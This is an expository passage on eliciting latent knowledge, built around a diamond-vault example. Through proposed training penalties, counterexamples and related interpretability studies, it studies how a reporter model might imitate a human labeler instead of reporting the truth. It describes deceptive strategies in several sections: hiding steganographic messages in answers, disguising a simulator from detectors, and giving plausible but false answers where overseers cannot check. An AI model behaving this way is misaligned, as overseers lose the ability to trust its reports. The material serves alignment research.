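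This repair fails if the message is stored redundantly. Suppose the noise flips each entry with probability 10 percent. If the change writes the message into nine entries and the reporter takes the majority, the noise corrupts the message in fewer than 1 run in 1,000, so the comparison would not catch the coded reporter. A translator that reads W from a single entry gives a different answer in 100 runs out of 1,000, but the comparison would not penalize it because this happens in both real and changed states.

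Adding a penalty for the number of changed entries helps in the simple vault, where the message requires nine changes and the honest change requires two. But if the predictor keeps 41 copies of W, the honest change requires at least 21, and the message is favored again. This combination works only where each fact is stored in fairly few places.

Another repair uses two different reporters, one to make the change and one to answer the questions. If they use different codes, the second cannot read the first one's message, and a simulator will answer incorrectly. A wrong answer shows only that at least one of the pair is bad, so the developers would penalize both and rely on many pairings to favor translators overall. However, reporters might arrive at the same code, or training might find one that can break another's code. If translation is complex enough, a simulator that can also break codes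 could still be simpler than a translator.

The repair that seemed most promising in 2022 puts a compressor between the two reporters. The first reporter makes its change in the full state, and the second answers from a compressed version. The compressor keeps what is needed to answer questions and discards the detail needed to reconstruct the footage. A message in an otherwise useless entry such as K would probably not survive the compression. But training penalizes the two reporters jointly, so it also rewards both for getting a message through, and they could hide it in changes that do affect the prediction.

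In a counterexample from the Alignment Research Center, the compressor itself simulates a person. It predicts the probability that person would assign to each possible world and encodes only those probabilities. This would discard the truth about the diamond along with the message. It is unclear whether such a compressor is computationally feasible. The Center expects the best compressor in practice to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

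Researchers now build question-answering systems that resemble these reporters. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses an encoder that compresses a model's activations into a small set of concepts without seeing the question, and a decoder that answers the question without seeing the original activations. This leaves less room for a coded message, but it does not specifically remove what a labeler would believe. LatentQA, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. A third language model writes the questions and their answers, so it acts as the labeler, with all the usual consequences if it is wrong. (A trained reader's accuracy may also come from its own training instead of from the model it reads, a confusion that Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, use mediation analysis to remove.)

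### Changing the input instead

Developers could also change the predictor's internal state indirectly, by changing its input. This is a restricted version of Demski's test because some internal states do not correspond to any input. People who discussed the idea found no new reason for it to fail, though it might require larger changes.

The restriction helps because the search cannot write a message in K if no input ever changes K. The search could still put a message in the input, such as a faint pattern in the earlier footage. The restriction also makes the third request much harder. To find a sequence of actions that removes the diamond and leaves the footage unchanged, the search would have to plan an undetectable theft, which is what the owner wanted to prevent.

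### Whether a model can tell that its state has changed

Demski's test assumes that the reporter treats a changed state like any other, but experiments on language models suggest that this may not always be true.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, altered the activations of nine of Anthropic's Claude models. To obtain a pattern for "all caps", for example, Lindsey subtracted a model's activations on a control text from its activations on text in capital letters. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject thoughts into its activations, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. With the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and correctly identified the concept about 20 percent of the time, before writing anything from which they could have inferred it.

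Other models also have some of this ability. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model reported the injection in 0.3 percent of cases, but in 39.9 percent when given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that training can reliably teach even much smaller models to detect such injections.

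Some of this apparent detection may come from a general push towards answering "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared questions about injected thoughts with control questions, and found that the injection made "yes" more likely for both by the same amount. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that Godet had independently raised the same concern. Such a push can explain why a model says that it detects something, but not why it names the right concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the model had 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, out of a possible 3.17 if all nine were equally common.

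These changes were probably easier to notice than those in Demski's test, which involves finding the smallest change that works. The experimenters also asked the models about the changes directly. But a reporter trained on the test would benefit from detecting changes, and *Steering Awareness* suggests that models can learn to detect them.

### Swapping states between two runs

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, commonly use a more restricted method called an *interchange intervention*. They run a model on two inputs, the base and the source, then repeat the base run with one part of the model's internal state replaced by the corresponding part from the source run (*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, 2021). *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that this uses only values that arise in the model.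 An interchange intervention therefore cannot set K to 1 if K is 0 in every run, whereas Demski's free search can.

These swaps test whether a simpler causal model correctly describes the network, which is called *causal abstraction*. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory, and *PLOT* (2026) gives a compact version of the usual test. Researchers choose a variable in the simple model and a part of the network that might correspond to it. For each pair of inputs, they copy the variable's value from the source to the base in the simple model, and do the same with the corresponding activations in the network. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the fraction of pairs for which the simple model's output and the network's output agree.

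In the vault example, suppose the base is a quiet day and the source is an open theft, and the developers copy only the predicted image from source to base, leaving W at "present". Under one simple model, the reporter's answer depends on the image and should change to "gone", while under another it depends on the diamond and should stay the same. On 100 such pairs, the plain simulator would always match the first model and the translator would always match the second. The developers don't need examples of hidden thefts for this test, because it uses only quiet days and open thefts, which the labeler already judges correctly.

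The image is also comparatively easy to find, because it is the predictor's output. If the answer changes, the reporter depends on the image and is not a translator. But an unchanged answer doesn't show that it is a translator, because it may still be the early stopper, which reads that the camera is under someone's control and doesn't use the image. To rule that out, the developers would have to find the part of the network that represents the diamond. In their training cases the diamond and the image always agree, so they could easily mistake the representation of one for that of the other.

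The mixed state is also unusual. Both of its parts come from real runs, but a present diamond and an empty pedestal never occur together in training, so a reporter's reaction to the combination might reveal little about its ordinary behavior.

Developers can use swaps for training as well as testing. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* trains a network until its internal structure matches a chosen causal model. If a predictor were trained this way, developers would know which part of it represents the diamond. However, the owner would have to supply the causal model, and a predictor restricted to the owner's understanding of the vault might lose the knowledge that made it useful.

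### What a model holds and what is right

Interchange tests need an expected answer for each swap. Researchers usually compute it with an algorithm they write for the task, so they must decide how the network should solve the task before studying how it does. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) takes the expected answers from the network instead. The researcher lists the possible answers and states a rule, such as that the base run should give the source run's answer after the swap.

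Their method searches for a small subspace of the network's activations that makes the rule hold. If h is the vector of activations and π is the projection that picks out the part of h in the subspace, then the swapped vector is

h(new) = π h(source) + (I − π) h(base).

The intervention replaces the base run's values in a subspace with those from the source run and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the subspace until the network's answers after this swap match the expected ones.

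Muratore and Mathis can also steer the model toward a chosen answer without a source run. A small controller calculates a change within the subspace, with a size limit based on the changes that real swaps produce. On a multiple-choice task, the model gave the chosen answer 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 34.2 percent when the same controller worked in a random subspace. On a task about carrying in addition, it did so only 63.7 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The controller does much the same job as step 3 of Demski's test, but has less freedom over where in the state it can write messages. The remaining steps of the test would still be needed to check whether the model's other answers fit the change.

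The result most directly relevant to the reporter comes from four-choice science questions. Muratore and Mathis used the open-weight, 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which answered 79.7 percent of the 2,241 training questions correctly. They trained subspaces on several targets, including the model's own probabilities for the four options, its top answer, and the correct answer. They then copied the values in each subspace from one held-out question (the source) into the model's run on another (the base), and checked whether the base run took on the answer the model had actually given to the source question.

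The choice of target mattered most for the 111 pairs in which the model had answered the source question wrongly. The base run took on that wrong answer in 85.9 percent of pairs when the subspace came from the model's own probabilities, 79.3 percent when it came from the model's top answer, and 72.1 percent when it came from the correct answers. Much of the gain came from keeping the model's confidence, since a target that preserved the top answer and its probability but spread the remaining probability evenly over the other answers reached 84.7 percent.

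The benchmark's usual score counts agreement with the correct answer and leaves out questions the model gets wrong. On that score, the subspace trained on correct answers was slightly ahead, at 71.45 percent against 70.03. A method can therefore score better against correct answers while being worse at locating what the model holds to be true. Similarly, developers who use correct labels to look for the predictor's view of the diamond may find the part of the network that best predicts the labels, and miss the part that carries the predictor's own conclusion when that conclusion is wrong.

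The evidence comes from only one model, at one layer and one position in the text. Muratore and Mathis also caution that more than one subspace may pass the test, and that a swap can change the output through a route unrelated to the variable in question.

"What the model holds" is also ambiguous in the vault example. Muratore and Mathis take the model's own answers as their target, and when a theft is hidden, a human simulator's own answer is that the diamond is "present". If their method were applied to that reporter, it would look for whatever carries the answer "present" from one run to another. If it worked perfectly, it would find the prediction of the labeler's belief rather than the predictor's information about the diamond.

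## Penalties and restrictions meant to favour honest answers

When the direct translator and the human simulator match the labels equally well, training's other preferences decide between them. Theorem 5.2 leaves room for this, because it covers only training strategies that are indifferent between equally capable agents. Developers could therefore penalize something that the simulator does and the translator doesn't, or withhold something that only the simulator needs. With a penalty, training would minimize

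loss + λ × penalty,

where λ is a positive number that sets the penalty's weight. On faultless labels the two losses are equal, so the reporter with the lower penalty wins for any λ. But training can choose any reporter that fits the labels, including a simulator with a few changes that lower its penalty. Most of the proposed penalties fail because of some modified simulator.

### What training prefers by default

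Christiano gives three reasons why ordinary training might favor the simulator. The first is that labelers make predictable mistakes, which only the simulator copies. The other two apply even when every label is correct.

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Christiano compares the complexity of the simulator and the translator when the predictor already models people. The simulator only has to look up which answer would end up in the training set. The translator needs rules for putting the predictor's state into words, and those rules contain a lot of information that can't be compressed. Christiano supposes, for illustration, that the simulator takes 1,000 bits to specify and the translator 10,000, on top of the world model that both need. If each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, the simulator is 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as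 the translator before training.

His remaining reason, from *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), applies even if the predictor has no other use for a model of people. As in the Game of Life example, the translator needs a direct conversion, c, from the predictor's descriptions to human ones. The simulator instead needs people's picture of the world, which consists of the probabilities P they give to different courses of events and the footage O they expect each to produce. If the predictor describes the world in ever finer detail, c has more to convert, but P and O stay the same.

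Optimists hope that c is short. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano takes this hope seriously. He disagrees with researchers who are very skeptical of the whole project mainly about method, since he wants to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem is hard. Christiano and colleagues think optimists implicitly hold one of two views. Some expect it to be easy to get honest answers even from arbitrarily capable systems. Others expect developers to manage with weaker systems, whose work people can check piece by piece, until those systems can help solve the harder problem.

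### The 2022 contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited people to propose better training methods. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, as 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. A proposal earned a prize if the judges thought it overcame every counterexample the Center had already listed. A prize did not mean the method worked, and the Center published a further counterexample to each family of prize-winning proposals.

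The contest kept the 2021 report's worst-case standard, under which a method is rejected if it fails in even one coherent world. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, describes the problem as particularly hard when the mismatch between the predictor's concepts and human ones is arbitrarily severe. Entrants therefore could not assume that c is short.

### Keeping the model from predicting the labeler

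If training favours the simulator because the predictor already models people, developers could try to keep information about people out of the predictor's training data. According to *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, the simulator would lose this advantage if the predictor knew nothing about humans. But some information is likely to leak, and a reporter that used it might end up somewhere between a translator and a simulator. Even approximate ignorance seems unachievable for a language model, because people wrote its training text.

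Hiding the information also does not address the cost of c. The labels show how people describe the world, so a reporter could learn P and O from its question-answering data alone. The same post compares the approach to "security through obscurity", because its safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system.

In one variation, an adversary tries to extract facts about people from the model's internal state, and training rewards the model for preventing this. The adversary must not already know those facts, or developers couldn't learn anything about the model from its success. But if they limit the adversary's time or computing power so that it can't learn the facts independently, the model may be able to hide them from it.

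Some contest entries left the predictor unchanged and looked for a model of a human inside the reporter. The human simulator reasons as a person would, so its activations should help another network predict people more than the translator's would. "Mind-blindness" regularization trains a detector to recover a separate human simulator's activations from the reporter's, and penalizes the reporter when the detector succeeds. Other entries measured how much the reporter would have to change to predict people well.

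These tests need a target other than the labels, because a translator's answers also predict the labels wherever the labeler is right. The Alignment Research Center suggests using questions people are unsure about, which the training set leaves out, or people's estimates of their own uncertainty.

The counterexample is a simulator that disguises its prediction of what a person would say. Suppose the prediction is "present". The simulator could take a random-looking bit from an irrelevant detail of the footage, store that bit in one place, and store whether it matches the prediction in another. Each stored value looks random on its own, and only the reporter's last step combines them. A detector that also combined them would catch this simulator, but much better disguises may exist. The Center points to indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that would make it impossible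 to use the reporter for almost anything except getting its answers. On Christiano's illustrative figures, the disguised simulator still needs fewer bits than the translator as long as the disguise adds fewer than 9,000 bits.

Developers could instead restrict the reporter's inputs. In one proposal, they give each of many reporters a random subset of the predictor's activations, hoping that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. Suppose a translator needs 10,000 particular activations and a simulator needs 10 others. If each activation has a 99.93 percent chance of inclusion, about 1 subset in 1,100 allows translation, but such a subset has only a 0.7 percent chance of lacking an activation the simulator needs. Dropping more activations would rule out simulation more often, but would leave almost no subsets that allow translation.

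Compressing the predictor's state, also tried as a way to block coded messages, would force a simulator to guess what the labeler saw. But it fails here too if the compressor does the simulating itself. The resulting summary scores better on the proposal's own measure than any a translator could use, because it discards everything people have no concept for.

### One world model with two heads

Christiano's scheme in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* keeps the human model and tries to cancel the advantage it gives the simulator. When a predictor already models people, adding a translator means specifying language twice, once in the model of how people talk and again in the translation rules, while the simulator only needs it specified once.

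An example with a tiny language shows how to avoid the duplication. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely ways to use the language's words, so specifying one takes 10 bits. The world model uses 10 bits to specify how people use the words. A simulator needs, say, 1 more bit to look up the labeler's answer, for a total of 11. A translator needs another 10 bits for its rules, for a total of 20.

Now suppose a model has two outputs, or *heads*. The intended head translates, and the instrumental head predicts the labeler. We first choose both heads, which takes 11 bits, then draw people's usage at random and redraw it until the heads agree on the training questions. If they agree only when the usage is correct, specifying the usage takes no further bits, so the total is 11 bits, the same as for the simulator alone.

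In general, let θ₁ be the parameters chosen before the check and θ₂ those drawn afterwards, which include everything about how people answer questions. If p is the fraction of draws of θ₂ for which the heads agree, then

total bits = bits(θ₁) + bits(θ₂) − log₂(1/p).

Christiano assumes a world model of N bits, where N is a trillion. θ₁ contains half of the model and both heads, which takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The other half takes N/2 − 10,000 bits, because only one random human model in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ uses language correctly. The total is N + 1,000 bits, which is again the same as for the simulator.

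No computer could carry out that many redraws. Christiano hopes to get the same preference from gradient descent by updating the two groups of parameters in turn, as developers do when they train two networks against each other. Even if this works, it only makes the two policies equally easy to learn. The reduction in complexity can't exceed the complexity of the intended head, since copying one head into the other would always make them agree.

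To favour honest answers, Christiano adds two ways of labeling. In the *simple* process, a person answers from what they see. The *complex* process combines recordings, computer records and many people's answers, with help from AI systems. The heads must agree on a small dataset where the simple process is right. The first head, whose answers the owner will use, must also fit a larger dataset in which the complex process has corrected some of the simple process's mistakes.

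Christiano assumes that predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits, predicting the complex process takes 2,000, and translating takes 10,000. The possible pairs then have these costs beyond N:

| First head | Second head | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | Predicts simple process | 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 |
| Translator | Predicts complex process | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Translator | Translator | 10,000 |
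| Predicts complex process | Predicts complex process | 2,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Translator | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Predicts simple process | At least 2,000, minus any saving from agreement |
| Predicts simple process | Any | Does not fit the corrected labels |

The pair that takes the fewest bits to specify has a translator as its first head, provided that agreement between the complex and simple processes saves less than 1,000 bits. Christiano expects this saving to be small because the complex process usually gives the same answer as the simple one.

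Simply adding staged thefts to the training set leaves a stronger simulator tied with the translator, because both fit every label. Both still fit every label under this scheme, but the simulator's longer description counts against it. The scheme therefore depends on the complex process being harder to predict than the simple one. Christiano hopes it will be if AI systems help with the labeling, since a model can't easily simulate others as large as itself. But he worries that predicting the simple process may require equally complicated tricks, and he calls his assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

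### Exploiting the agreement check

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), a follow-up based on joint work with Christiano, describes several ways for a bad model to exploit the scheme. The check gives a discount for any condition that few random models satisfy, and a model can choose the condition through how its heads are designed. For example, the heads could disagree whenever the world model fails to predict one half of an input from the other. Random world models almost never make that prediction correctly, so the discount could cover most of the trillion bits.

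Such a model doesn't need a translator. Adding one would take 10,000 bits and might save almost none elsewhere, because a world model that predicts the data so well already specifies how people talk.

The follow-up's proposed repair checks that the heads agree on every possible input, not just those in the dataset. The heads must still be free to disagree where people would be mistaken, so the check has to skip questions that people wouldn't understand. This creates the "rocks for brains" problem: if a draw of θ₂ describes people who understand nothing, the check skips every question and the heads pass. Agreement is then too common to provide the reduction in complexity that was supposed to offset the translator's complexity.

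A model could also describe people who avoid some complicated event, such as living for a million years, so that it never has to work out what people would say in that situation. One possible remedy for the rocks-for-brains problem is to define a class of basic factual questions without referring to people. The follow-up suggests that this may not be very difficult, but leaves it as future work.

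The scheme has a further weakness when the predictor and people use different concepts. It offsets the complexity of the translation rules by using them to work out how people talk. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano doubts that it would offset the complexity of c in the same way. People's picture of the world may be fairly simple, so describing it directly could be simpler than deriving it from c. He considers the argument shaky but thinks the problem is probably real.

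### Short, fast and specialized reporters

A simpler approach is to penalize a reporter for its length or running time. This favors the translator when the predictor's concepts are close to human ones. Suppose a translator needs 10 bits for each of the predictor's concepts and a simulator needs a million bits in all. The translator is shorter if the predictor has 50,000 concepts (500,000 bits) but longer if it has a million (10 million bits). A time penalty has the same weakness if the translator has to search more of the predictor's state as the predictor grows.

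One reply is that the simulator would grow too, because stronger AI systems would help with the labeling. The Alignment Research Center accepts that a simulator of such labelers might be too slow or complex for training to favour it, but asks for an argument that the extra complexity would be needed to predict the training labels. Christiano considers having AI assistants gather observations in increasingly ingenious ways, but suspects that a simulator could estimate what they would find without modelling the details of their methods. He thinks the approach would either make the sensors impossible to fool or give the translator only a modest, constant advantage.

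Christiano and colleagues also propose penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of different predictors it works with. A translator is specific to one predictor and produces gibberish if someone rearranges that predictor's internal variables. The simulator reads only the footage, so it keeps giving plausible answers.

A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by memorizing the predictor it expects, simulating a person when it finds that predictor, and giving nonsense answers otherwise. If the predictor takes 2,000 bits to describe, this reporter needs about 3,000 bits on Christiano's earlier figures, far fewer than the translator's 10,000. A predictor that short could still be a physical simulation of a vast number of atoms, because the same few laws apply to all of them. If the predictor takes a trillion bits to describe, the reporter can't feasibly memorize it. Christiano and colleagues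 therefore think the penalty has significant promise when the reporter is much simpler than its predictor, which seems to be the typical case.

Two contest entries extended the penalty to reporters that are easy to adapt to other predictors. Obfuscation defeats this version too, because it can make adapting the reporter as hard as building a new simulator.

### Answers that vary and answers that vary smoothly

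When two worlds have the same footage but different facts, only the translator's answers differ between them. Developers might therefore reward answers that are hard to predict or that respond strongly to changes in the predictor's state.

A simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number from which a program generates random-looking choices. When a person would be unsure, the simulator picks an answer at random, giving each one the same probability the person would. Suppose a person would see a 50% chance of theft in each of 200 later cases, and 100 of them are thefts. The translator answers "gone" in those 100 cases. The simulator also answers "gone" about 100 times, but only about 50 of those answers are correct. Its answers vary as much as the translator's, and the training set can't be used to detect the errors because it contains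 only questions on which people were confident.

The Alignment Research Center gave the best of these entries honorable mentions rather than prizes, because it had already listed the counterexample.

Another contest entry used the opposite idea, *continuity*, which means that small changes in the world should produce small changes in the answers. Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a quiet room in front of the camera and steals the diamond. In successive attempts, the screen takes one second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter. On the tenth attempt, it goes up between two frames, so nobody watching can see it happen. The translator answers "gone" all ten times. The simulator answers "gone" nine times and then "present", although the ninth and tenth attempts are nearly identical.

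Developers could penalize the jump by comparing the answers for pairs of cases in which the predictor's internal states are close. This works only if close states represent similar worlds. A predictor that stores information as sentences could represent a stolen diamond by adding the word "not". The correct answer would then have to change abruptly after a tiny change in the state, so the penalty may penalize the translator more than the simulator.

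Even if developers asked for a smoother predictor, physical events could still make answers change abruptly. A ball may clear a wall that it would have hit at a slightly lower speed, so a small change in speed can greatly change its position a few seconds later. The Center has not found a definition of continuity under which the translator is reliably more continuous than the simulator.

Developers could also have a person compare answers across similar cases. If the reporter describes tampering only where someone could notice it, the pattern may look suspicious even though each answer seems reasonable. A bad reporter would then have to give consistent answers across many cases, perhaps without any information about which ones the person will compare. Christiano and colleagues suspect that it usually could, and that with a large enough predictor this would take less computation than translation.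 But they call their argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check may give the translator a large computational advantage.

### Answers that help another system

A random reporter's answers vary without being useful, so about half of the prize-winning entries rewarded reporters whose answers help a second AI system with a task, most often guessing the predictor's activations. If the random reporter uses the predictor's state as a seed in a complicated way, a second system with limited computing power may be unable to work backwards from the answers to that state. The translator's answers contain information in a simpler form.

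A reporter can also help through *steganography*, hiding a message in something that looks ordinary. If it has eight equally natural ways to phrase "the diamond is present", its choice of phrase can carry three bits. Restricting it to "yes" and "no" removes that channel, but the reporter can still encode a message in its answers to questions that nobody can check. Twenty such answers can carry 20 bits. If each true answer has an independent 5 percent chance of being "yes", truthful answers carry only 5.7 bits, so training would favor the hidden message.

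Entrants responded by requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The reporter can then hide its message only by choosing which complete, plausible world to describe. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of events on the far side of the moon, which the reporter could describe in many ways without affecting its other answers about the vault. Developers could exclude such questions, but the possibility of tampering gives the reporter freedom on more relevant ones. Once a person thinks tampering is possible, many different stories fit the footage, some with tampering and some without, and the reporter can choose whichever best encodes its message.

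The Center isn't sure that a reporter could encode messages this way with a reasonable amount of computation. It treated this as a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that failed only if that assumption was true.

Making the reporter useful to a person works less well. If the goal is to help someone predict later footage, the simulator may help more than the translator. The simulator already has the predicted footage, so it can choose answers that lead someone with a mistaken picture of the vault to the right prediction.

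A related proposal has the predictor hand part of its reasoning to a helper system that uses human concepts. The reporter translates the predictor's unfinished work for the helper, then translates the result back. This could save computation if the reporter is a translator, but not if it is a simulator, which would already have done the helper's work.

But honest translation may not be the best way to use the helper. The reporter could describe a fictional computer in the corner of the vault and imply that its output will determine what happens next. The helper would work out what the computer does, so the predictor could use the helper to run any calculation it needed. The resulting description would have almost nothing to do with the real vault.

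### Building up from a weak predictor

If direct translation is easiest when the predictor is simple, developers could start with a simple predictor and train a series of increasingly capable ones, each with its own reporter. They would penalize the complexity of the change from one reporter to the next, rather than the complexity of each reporter. Updating a translator for a slightly better predictor might take fewer bits than replacing it with a simulator. The Alignment Research Center connects this with a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because small updates are enough to keep it honest.

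The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, it might begin by modelling individual cells and later add a model that uses gliders. At first it could calculate predictions from both models and give the glider model only 1 percent of the weight. The predictor changes gradually, but the reporter needs a whole new set of translation rules.

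Suppose translating the glider model takes 10,000 bits and adding a simulator for it takes 1,000. The penalty then favors adding the simulator, so the reporter answers honestly from information stored as cells but simulates a person for information stored as gliders. As the predictor relies more on gliders, more of the reporter's answers come from the simulator.

Intermediate models might make the change more gradual, especially if translating between cells and gliders is useful to the predictor itself. The Center can easily imagine that the predictor would do better to use those bits to improve the glider model directly.

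### How much a worst-case failure matters

Several other entries had the same problem. Randomly hiding parts of the input makes simulating people harder, but a simulator could allow for what it can't see. Training many reporters and favoring those that agree would help only if some were already translators. Training in a simulated world, where developers know all the facts, avoids this problem but requires a wide range of extremely realistic simulations. A reporter that translates in the simulated world might still simulate people on real data.

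Many of the counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. Adding a disguise, a random seed or a memorized predictor makes the simulator more complex or slower, but the initial gap is large enough that it keeps its advantage. If translation is simple and fast in real networks, these counterexamples no longer work, and some of the penalties may be unnecessary.

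When the gap between the translator and the simulator is intermediate, a penalty could determine which one is favored. Suppose the translator takes 4,000 more bits than the simulator, and disguising the simulator from a detector adds 5,000. The penalty then favors the translator, but it would fail if the gap were 9,000. Several penalties together might give the translator a larger advantage, unless a single disguise worked against all of them.

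Some counterexamples also rest on more assumptions than others. The ones based on random seeds and obfuscation require little beyond a large gap in the computation required. Hiding messages in the choice of a plausible world also requires an efficient way to encode them, and the Alignment Research Center isn't sure that its simulating compressor is computationally feasible. Proposals that fail only under these extra assumptions seem better candidates for practical use than rewards for variable answers.

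Christiano and colleagues defend the worst-case standard partly because they can examine many methods on paper in the time it takes to test one by experiment. They can also examine methods for systems more capable than any that exist. They expect failed methods to be useful, both as techniques to draw on and as a guide to what developers should measure. In December 2021, before the contest, their report put Christiano's estimate of the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent.

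Developers could partly measure how much harder it is to learn truthful reporting than to learn to imitate the labeler. In a simulated vault, they could use the same predictor to train two reporters, one on the true facts about hidden thefts and the other on the labeler's mistaken verdicts. If both learned from similar numbers of examples, even a modest penalty might be enough to favour the truthful reporter. If the truthful reporter needed a hundred times as many, the worst-case counterexamples would look much more realistic. The measurement would cover only thefts that someone knew how to simulate, and the difference in difficulty could grow as the predictor's concepts moved further from human ones.

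## Treating the labeler as a variable in the data

A penalty leaves the label as the target of training and is meant to influence which of the matching reporters training finds. Developers could instead have the system use the label as evidence about the diamond. In the vault, the diamond (W) and the label (L) are separate variables, connected by a labeler who is sometimes wrong. A system that models this connection can learn from a label without having to give the same answer.

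### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

Statisticians have treated the labeler as a variable since the 1970s. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied anaesthetists who had each judged the same patients' fitness for a general anaesthetic. The correct verdicts were unknown, so Dawid and Skene treated each patient's true fitness as a latent variable. They gave each doctor a set of error rates, meaning how often that doctor gives each verdict for each true level of fitness.

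Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be present or gone before anyone looks. A labeler who is right 90 percent of the time in either case is nine times as likely to write "present" when the diamond is there as when it is gone, so one such label makes the odds that it is there 9 to 1. If three labelers write "present" and their errors are independent, the odds multiply to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If all three rely on one camera and are wrong exactly when it misleads them, the odds stay at 9 to 1, because the extra labels add no information.

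Dawid and Skene's method estimates the labelers' error rates and the true answer for each case together. It starts with a guess about each case, such as the majority verdict. It then counts how often each labeler disagrees with the guesses, uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

This can work because labelers who are usually right usually agree. Suppose labeler i is right with probability aᵢ whether or not the diamond is there, and the labelers' errors are independent. If labelers i and j agree on a fraction gᵢⱼ of cases, then

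2gᵢⱼ − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1).

If three labelers make independent errors on yes-or-no cases and every pair agrees 82 percent of the time, then either all three are right 90 percent of the time or all three are right 10 percent of the time. Developers can choose between these only by assuming that the labelers do better than chance.

Three labelers are generally enough to estimate the error rates, even if each labeler has one rate for present diamonds and another for missing ones. There are then seven unknowns, the six error rates and how often the diamond is missing, and the eight possible patterns of three labels have seven independent frequencies. With two labelers, there are five unknowns but only three independent frequencies. The calculation requires that the diamond is sometimes present and sometimes missing, that every labeler's verdicts carry some information, and that the labelers'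 errors are independent given whether the diamond is there.

Under those conditions, the method can even correct a systematic error. A labeler who misses half of all open thefts always errs in the same direction, but the method can detect this from the other labelers' verdicts, as long as those labelers don't tend to miss the same thefts.

### Errors that the labelers share

Suppose three labelers watch the same film, which covers 800 quiet days, 150 days with open thefts and 50 with hidden thefts. Each misreads the film in 10 percent of cases, and their errors are independent given what it shows. Dawid and Skene's model therefore fits the labels perfectly, but the latent variable it recovers is whether the film shows the diamond rather than whether the diamond is there. With enough data of this kind, the model estimates that the diamond is gone on 15 percent of days, when the true figure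 is 20 percent.

If all three labelers write "present", the model estimates the odds that the diamond is there at about 4,100 to 1. The true odds are about 16 to 1, because almost all such cases come from the 800 quiet days or the 50 hidden thefts. A fourth labeler who agrees raises the model's estimate to about 37,000 to 1 but doesn't change the true odds.

Checking the model's fit would not expose the mistake. The labels from four labelers give 15 independent frequencies for nine unknowns, so developers can test whether a single two-valued latent variable explains the labels. The model would pass this test because the image is such a variable.

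Developers therefore need sources of evidence that fail for different reasons, such as the film, a floor sensor and a nightly inspection. They can treat each source as a labeler and count everyone who watches the film as a single labeler. This method fails if a thief defeats all the sources at once.

Separating the label from the truth also matters when label errors are random, if the reporter has access to the errors' effects. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) proves a result of this kind for sequences of values from a causal graph, where each value's sign may flip at random. A predictor that also uses a value's effects predicts the recorded value better than one that ignores them, but predicts the unflipped value worse.

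Suppose that, in the vault example, a labeler presses the wrong key in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the reporter can read a log that copies each label. A reporter that repeats the log matches all 1,000 labels, including the 100 wrong ones. The translator answers every case correctly, so it matches only 900. Arpit's model has no labeler and its flips are independent, so the theorem does not cover shared illusions.

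### Facts and claims

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues describe the Scientist AI predictor, which extends the idea from labels to everything people write. It has a true-or-false variable for each of a vast number of statements in natural language, mathematics and code, and it estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context.

Before training, a process called *contextualization* turns every source into one of two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, a proven statement, or the output of a computation. A *communication act* records that a named source said something, along with details such as the date. Most text becomes communication acts. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a record that the society made the claim in 2025. The predictor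 can assign high probability to that record while giving the claim itself almost none.

In the vault example, the label is recorded as "the labeler wrote that the diamond was present", and the film is recorded as a measurement from the camera. Whether the diamond is actually present is not recorded, so it is a latent variable. The owner can ask about the diamond or about what the labeler would say, and only the second question requires a human simulator.

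A companion model, the Explainer, generates latent statements that might account for a record. If a source makes a claim, the latent statements must include one saying that the claim is true. The predictor assigns a probability to each statement, and training adjusts these probabilities to account for the records.

Suppose labelers read the film perfectly in the same 1,000 cases. They write "present" on all the days when the diamond is there (80 percent) and on a quarter of the days when it is gone. The probability of that label is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. Given that label, the predictor should put the probability that the diamond is there at 0.8/0.85, or about 94 percent.

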